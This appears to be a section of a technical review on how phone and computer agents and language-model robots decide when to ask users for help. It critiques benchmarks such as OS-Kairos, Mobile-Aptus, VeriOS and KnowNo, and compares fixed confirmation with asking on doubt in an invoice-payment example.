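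This question includes the agent's reading, the alternative reading, and what depends on the answer. The user can see from the alternative which digit to check, and from the consequence how carefully to check it. "Pay 1,880?" leaves out the alternative, and "Confidence is low, please take over" doesn't show the user where to look.

A confidence score alone doesn't give the agent a second reading to offer the user, but the agent can get one from the probabilities of the digits or from repeated readings that disagree. It should also let the user answer "neither", because the true total might be a third number, such as 1,380. If the total is missing from the picture, the agent should say so and ask for the amount, since offering two guesses would encourage the user to pick one.

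### A score at every step

Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *OS-Kairos*, trained a phone agent to give a score from 1 to 5 with each action and to hand the step to a person when the score is below 4. They obtained the training scores as follows:

1. OS-Atlas-Pro-7B, an open agent, proposes the next action for one of 1,000 instructions on a real phone.
2. GPT-4o, which also receives the output of a text-recognition program, proposes its own action for the same step.
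3. GPT-4o grades the agent's action against its own. A different type of action gets at most 3, and a click far from GPT-4o's click loses points.
4. If the grade is below 5, the phone carries out GPT-4o's action, and the process continues from the next screen.
5. The researchers clean up the records and train the agent to write each action together with its grade.

The agent learns to predict whether GPT-4o would approve of its action. If both models misread a digit in the same way, GPT-4o can give the step a score of 5, which teaches the agent to be confident in the mistake. GPT-4o is also an imperfect judge, since it completed only 39% of the test tasks by itself.

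OS-Kairos completed 88.2% of the test tasks, compared with 14.3% for the original agent. But the test fills in the correct action whenever the agent hands over a step, so the 88.2% includes perfect human help. The same agent, fine-tuned on the same tasks without the option to ask, completed 55.9%. According to GPT-4o's grades, 71% of the requests for help were needed, and 96% of the steps the agent took by itself were safe for it to take alone.

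It is hard to tell how much of this asking comes from doubt about the screen. Cheng and colleagues chose instructions that involve missing information, the model's own hallucinations and shortcuts, and outside interruptions such as pop-ups, but they give a single score for all of them. One clue is that in about nine out of ten of its errors, the original agent picked the right type of action but the wrong place, text or direction. It chose the right type of action in 95.9% of steps but got the whole action right in only 61.4%.

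A click counts as correct if it lands within 14% of the screen's width from the recorded position, or about 150 pixels on a screen 1,080 pixels wide, so these were large errors. The agent must often have chosen the wrong control, because it either misread the screen or had the wrong plan.

### Asking less often

In *OS-Kairos*, 29% of the agent's requests to the user were unnecessary. Wu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Mobile-Aptus*, tried to reduce this share by correcting the agent's scores. They started with an agent trained in the same way and looked for training steps where its score and the recorded score fell on opposite sides of the threshold, so that it would ask when it shouldn't or fail to ask when it should. For each of these steps, they found similar steps by comparing text and screenshots. They then built pairs of replies, one with the recorded score and one with a wrong score,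 and trained the agent to prefer the reply with the recorded score.

The table compares the two agents on the OS-Kairos test tasks. The needed and unneeded requests per task are calculated from the first two rows.

| | OS-Kairos | Mobile-Aptus |
|---|---|---|
| Requests per task | 1.59 | 1.06 |
| Share of requests that were needed | 70.8% | 84.8% |
| Unneeded requests per task | 0.47 | 0.16 |
| Needed requests per task | 1.12 | 0.90 |
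| Steps correct | 95.9% | 88.6% |
| Tasks completed | 88.2% | 68.3% |

The correction removed about two thirds of the unneeded requests, but also about a fifth of the needed ones. Over 100 tasks, Mobile-Aptus makes 53 fewer requests and completes 20 fewer tasks, or about 2.7 fewer requests for each additional failure. This is an improvement only if a failed task is less harmful than about three interruptions, and a failed payment is clearly more harmful than that.

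Wu and colleagues argue that task completion is a poor measure for agents that ask, since an agent that asked at every step would complete every task. They are right, but weighing completion against interruptions requires measuring how much interruptions bother people, which they did not do. In a trial of 50 tasks on real phones, Mobile-Aptus made 0.64 requests per task and completed 62% of tasks, while OS-Kairos made 0.96 and completed 70%. The difference in completion is four tasks, so it could be chance.

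Both agents ask the user far more often on unfamiliar screens. When the researchers trained them on the OS-Kairos data and tested them on AITZ, another phone benchmark, Mobile-Aptus made 5.18 requests per task and OS-Kairos made 6.42. AITZ tasks average about seven steps, so both agents were asking for help at most steps.

### Classifying the scene, then asking

VeriOS, an agent that Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *VeriOS*, built for phones, computers, tablets and websites, decides whether to ask by sorting each screen into one of five categories:

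- a normal scene
- an anomaly, such as a pop-up or a lost connection
- a sensitive action, such as one that releases the user's location
- missing information in the instruction
- several options that all fit the instruction

In a normal scene, the agent acts by itself. In other scenes, it asks the user a question and uses the answer to choose its action. The user only has to reply in words, whereas an OS-Kairos user has to supply the action.

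Wu and colleagues collected 622 annotated screenshots and split each training example in two. The first half trains the agent to produce the category and question from the instruction and screenshot. The second half adds the question and the user's answer, and trains the agent to produce the action. Reinforcement learning then rewards the agent as much for the category and question together as for the action.

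Existing agents identified the category correctly in 47% to 61% of test cases, compared with 80% for the 7B version of VeriOS after the first stage of training. The 32B version chose the right action more often than the 7B version (69% against 57%) but identified the category correctly less often (75% against 80%), so a model that chooses actions more accurately is not necessarily better at identifying when to ask.

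The paper reports that after reinforcement learning, the 32B version chose the right action in 73.8% of cases, compared with 54.0% for the best existing agent. The 73.8% figure doesn't match the paper's results by category, which average about 70% when weighted by the number of cases in each.

The case numbers also show what VeriOS asks about. The published percentages imply 187 test cases, of which 105 call for a question:

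| Reason to ask | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Several options fit | 42 | 40% |
| Sensitive action | 27 | 26% |
| Anomaly on the screen | 22 | 21% |
| Information missing from the instruction | 14 | 13% |

Of the questions, 53% concern what the user wants, 26% concern risk and 21% concern interruptions. None of the categories covers doubt about whether the agent has read something correctly. In the invoice example, VeriOS might ask before paying because a payment is sensitive, but it would ask for permission and not mention the doubtful digit. It might also type 1,880 without asking, because the payment form looks normal.

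### When only the request is unclear

RecAgent, Hao and colleagues' phone agent, asks the user only about decision uncertainty. It handles crowded screens without the user, shortlisting elements by matching keywords, comparing meanings and using a language model. In one example, this cuts 47 elements to 5. If an action doesn't have the intended effect, the agent goes back, removes the chosen element from the list and tries another.

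RecAgent chose the right element on 43 of 62 crowded screens, three more than the agent it builds on. Keyword matching alone made the result worse, probably because it often left the right element off the shortlist.

RecAgent considers asking the user only after an action has succeeded, when a separate prompt checks whether it needs to know a user preference. It therefore asks only when a request is unclear. A wrong invoice total would probably pass both the success check and the preference check, because the field contains the amount the agent meant to type. Hao and colleagues left the asking module out of their benchmark tests, so there are no results on whether it asks at the right moments.

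In *Navi-plus*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2025) studied only questions about the instruction. They used a language model to remove one detail from each instruction in a set of recorded phone and web tasks. They then added a question and an answer that supply the missing detail, and trained two agents to ask for it.

The larger agent got 67.6% of steps right on the phone tasks with complete instructions, 59.6% with a detail missing, and 67.2% when it could ask. It still seems to have missed many of the questions it should have asked. About 94% of its questions were correctly timed, but its F1 score, which combines this precision with the share of needed questions asked, was only 0.60. If Cheng and colleagues calculated F1 in the usual way, the agent asked about 44% of the questions it should have. Its accuracy may have recovered almost fully because the recorded tasks supply the answer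 to later steps even when the agent doesn't ask.

Questions asked earlier than in the recording also count as well timed in the 94% precision figure. When they don't count, precision is 46%. Asking early is fine when the instruction lacks a delivery date, since the user can supply it at any time. But the agent can't ask about a misread digit before it has opened the invoice, and it has to ask before it pays. Training on incomplete instructions therefore doesn't teach an agent when to ask whether it has read something correctly.

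### Robots that ask for help

KnowNo is a 2023 method for deciding when a robot that plans with a language model should ask the user. The language model lists several possible next actions and scores each one. The software keeps every action whose score passes a threshold, set by conformal prediction on past cases with known correct answers. If one action remains, the robot carries it out, and if several remain, it asks. For example, a robot told to put the bowl in the microwave might keep both a plastic bowl and a metal bowl as options and ask which one the user means.

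A permitted error rate of 10% means the kept options include the right one in 90% of cases on average. But KnowNo's language model receives a text description of the scene, so the guarantee assumes the description is correct. If the kitchen robot's camera system describes the salt jar as sugar and the sugar jar as salt, the planner has one clear option, and the robot brings the salt without asking.

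A developer can include errors of perception by calibrating with camera images, so that misread labels affect the threshold. With 99 calibration cases and a permitted error rate of 10%, the threshold is the tenth-lowest score that a right option received. The result depends on how common confident misreadings are:

- If the robot misreads a label in 5 of the 99 cases and gives the right jar a score near zero, those cases fall within the permitted errors. The threshold stays at a useful level, and the robot asks no questions about such misreadings.
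- If it does so in 15 cases, the tenth-lowest score is itself near zero. Almost every option then passes, and the robot asks nearly every time.

In both cases the guarantee holds, but the robot does not ask selectively about the labels it has misread. To do so, it would need lower scores for misread labels than for correctly read ones.

### The person who answers

Tests of agents that ask for help usually assume an ideal user. The benchmark tests of OS-Kairos and Mobile-Aptus insert the recorded correct action when the agent asks, and those of VeriOS and Navi-plus use prepared answers. People helped in the real-phone trials, but the researchers counted completed tasks and did not record whether people checked the screen or how they felt about the interruptions.

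The results depend heavily on who answers. When Wu and colleagues replaced the ideal user with a system built on GPT-4o, the share of tasks that Mobile-Aptus completed fell from 68% to 47%. In Cheng and colleagues' tests on real phones, OS-Kairos completed 70% of tasks when a person answered and 32% when GPT-4o did. Asking might also help much less when the user is distracted.

People probably check more carefully when they often find something to correct. About 71% of OS-Kairos's requests on its own test tasks were needed, so its users would regularly find something. If an agent instead asks for approval of all 1,000 invoices in the earlier example, only 39 have wrong amounts. The user sees about 25 correct payments for each wrong one, and may learn that clicking "yes" is always safe.

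An agent can make careless approval harder by hiding its own reading. It shows the user an enlarged image of the total and asks them to type the amount, so they have to look at the digits. A match is much better evidence that the agent's reading is correct than a click on "yes". Typing takes more effort, so this method suits a few doubtful amounts but would be tedious for 1,000.

The user also needs to see what the agent saw. An agent may be working on a remote computer when its question reaches the user's phone, and the user may not have the invoice at hand. A picture of the total solves this for most people, but a blind user may need the agent to check the line items or contact the supplier instead. An outdated screenshot can mislead the user as well as the agent, so the agent should take a new one before it asks.

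An agent can interrupt the user less by grouping its questions. If it has 100 poorly scanned invoices to pay, it can process the legible ones first, then show the user a single list of the doubtful totals with an image of each. Grouping works only when the tasks can wait and later steps don't depend on the answers.

### Fixed confirmation or asking on doubt?

Under a fixed confirmation rule, the software asks the user before every action of a certain kind, such as a purchase or deletion, however confident the agent is. The rule therefore works even if the agent hasn't detected that it misread something, but the user has to catch the error.

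The earlier invoices can be used to compare the two approaches. The agent misreads 9 of 900 clean invoices and 30 of 100 poor scans. A wrong payment costs 50 and a question costs 1.

| Policy | Questions | Errors the user catches | Wrong payments left | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask about the poor scans | 100 | 90% of 30 | 12 | 700 |
| Confirm every payment | 1,000 | 90% of 39 | 3.9 | 1,195 |
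| Confirm every payment, careless user | 1,000 | 50% of 39 | 19.5 | 1,975 |

Confirming every payment prevents the most errors if the user checks each one carefully, but it takes 900 more questions than asking only about the poor scans. Its total cost is lower only when a wrong payment costs more than about 111. If approving every payment makes the user careless and they catch only half of the errors, asking only about the poor scans is better whatever a wrong payment costs, because it leaves fewer wrong payments and takes fewer questions.

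The two approaches also miss different errors:

| Error | Fixed confirmation | Asking on doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Confident misreading of a clean invoice | Caught if the user compares the amount with the invoice | Missed |
| Doubtful digit copied into a spreadsheet | Missed, because no purchase or deletion takes place | Caught |
| Correctly read file that the user wanted to keep | Caught if the user notices the file name | Missed, unless the agent also doubts the request |
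| Wrong account number saved in an earlier step | Missed if the confirmation shows only the name and amount | Caught if the agent doubted the number when it read it |

A developer can combine them by having the agent ask the user to confirm every payment above a certain amount, and smaller ones only when the reading is doubtful. The confirmation should show the relevant part of the invoice next to the amount in the payment form, so that the user can compare the two numbers and spot a misreading even when the agent is confident. The user can't make this comparison if the message shows only the agent's reading.
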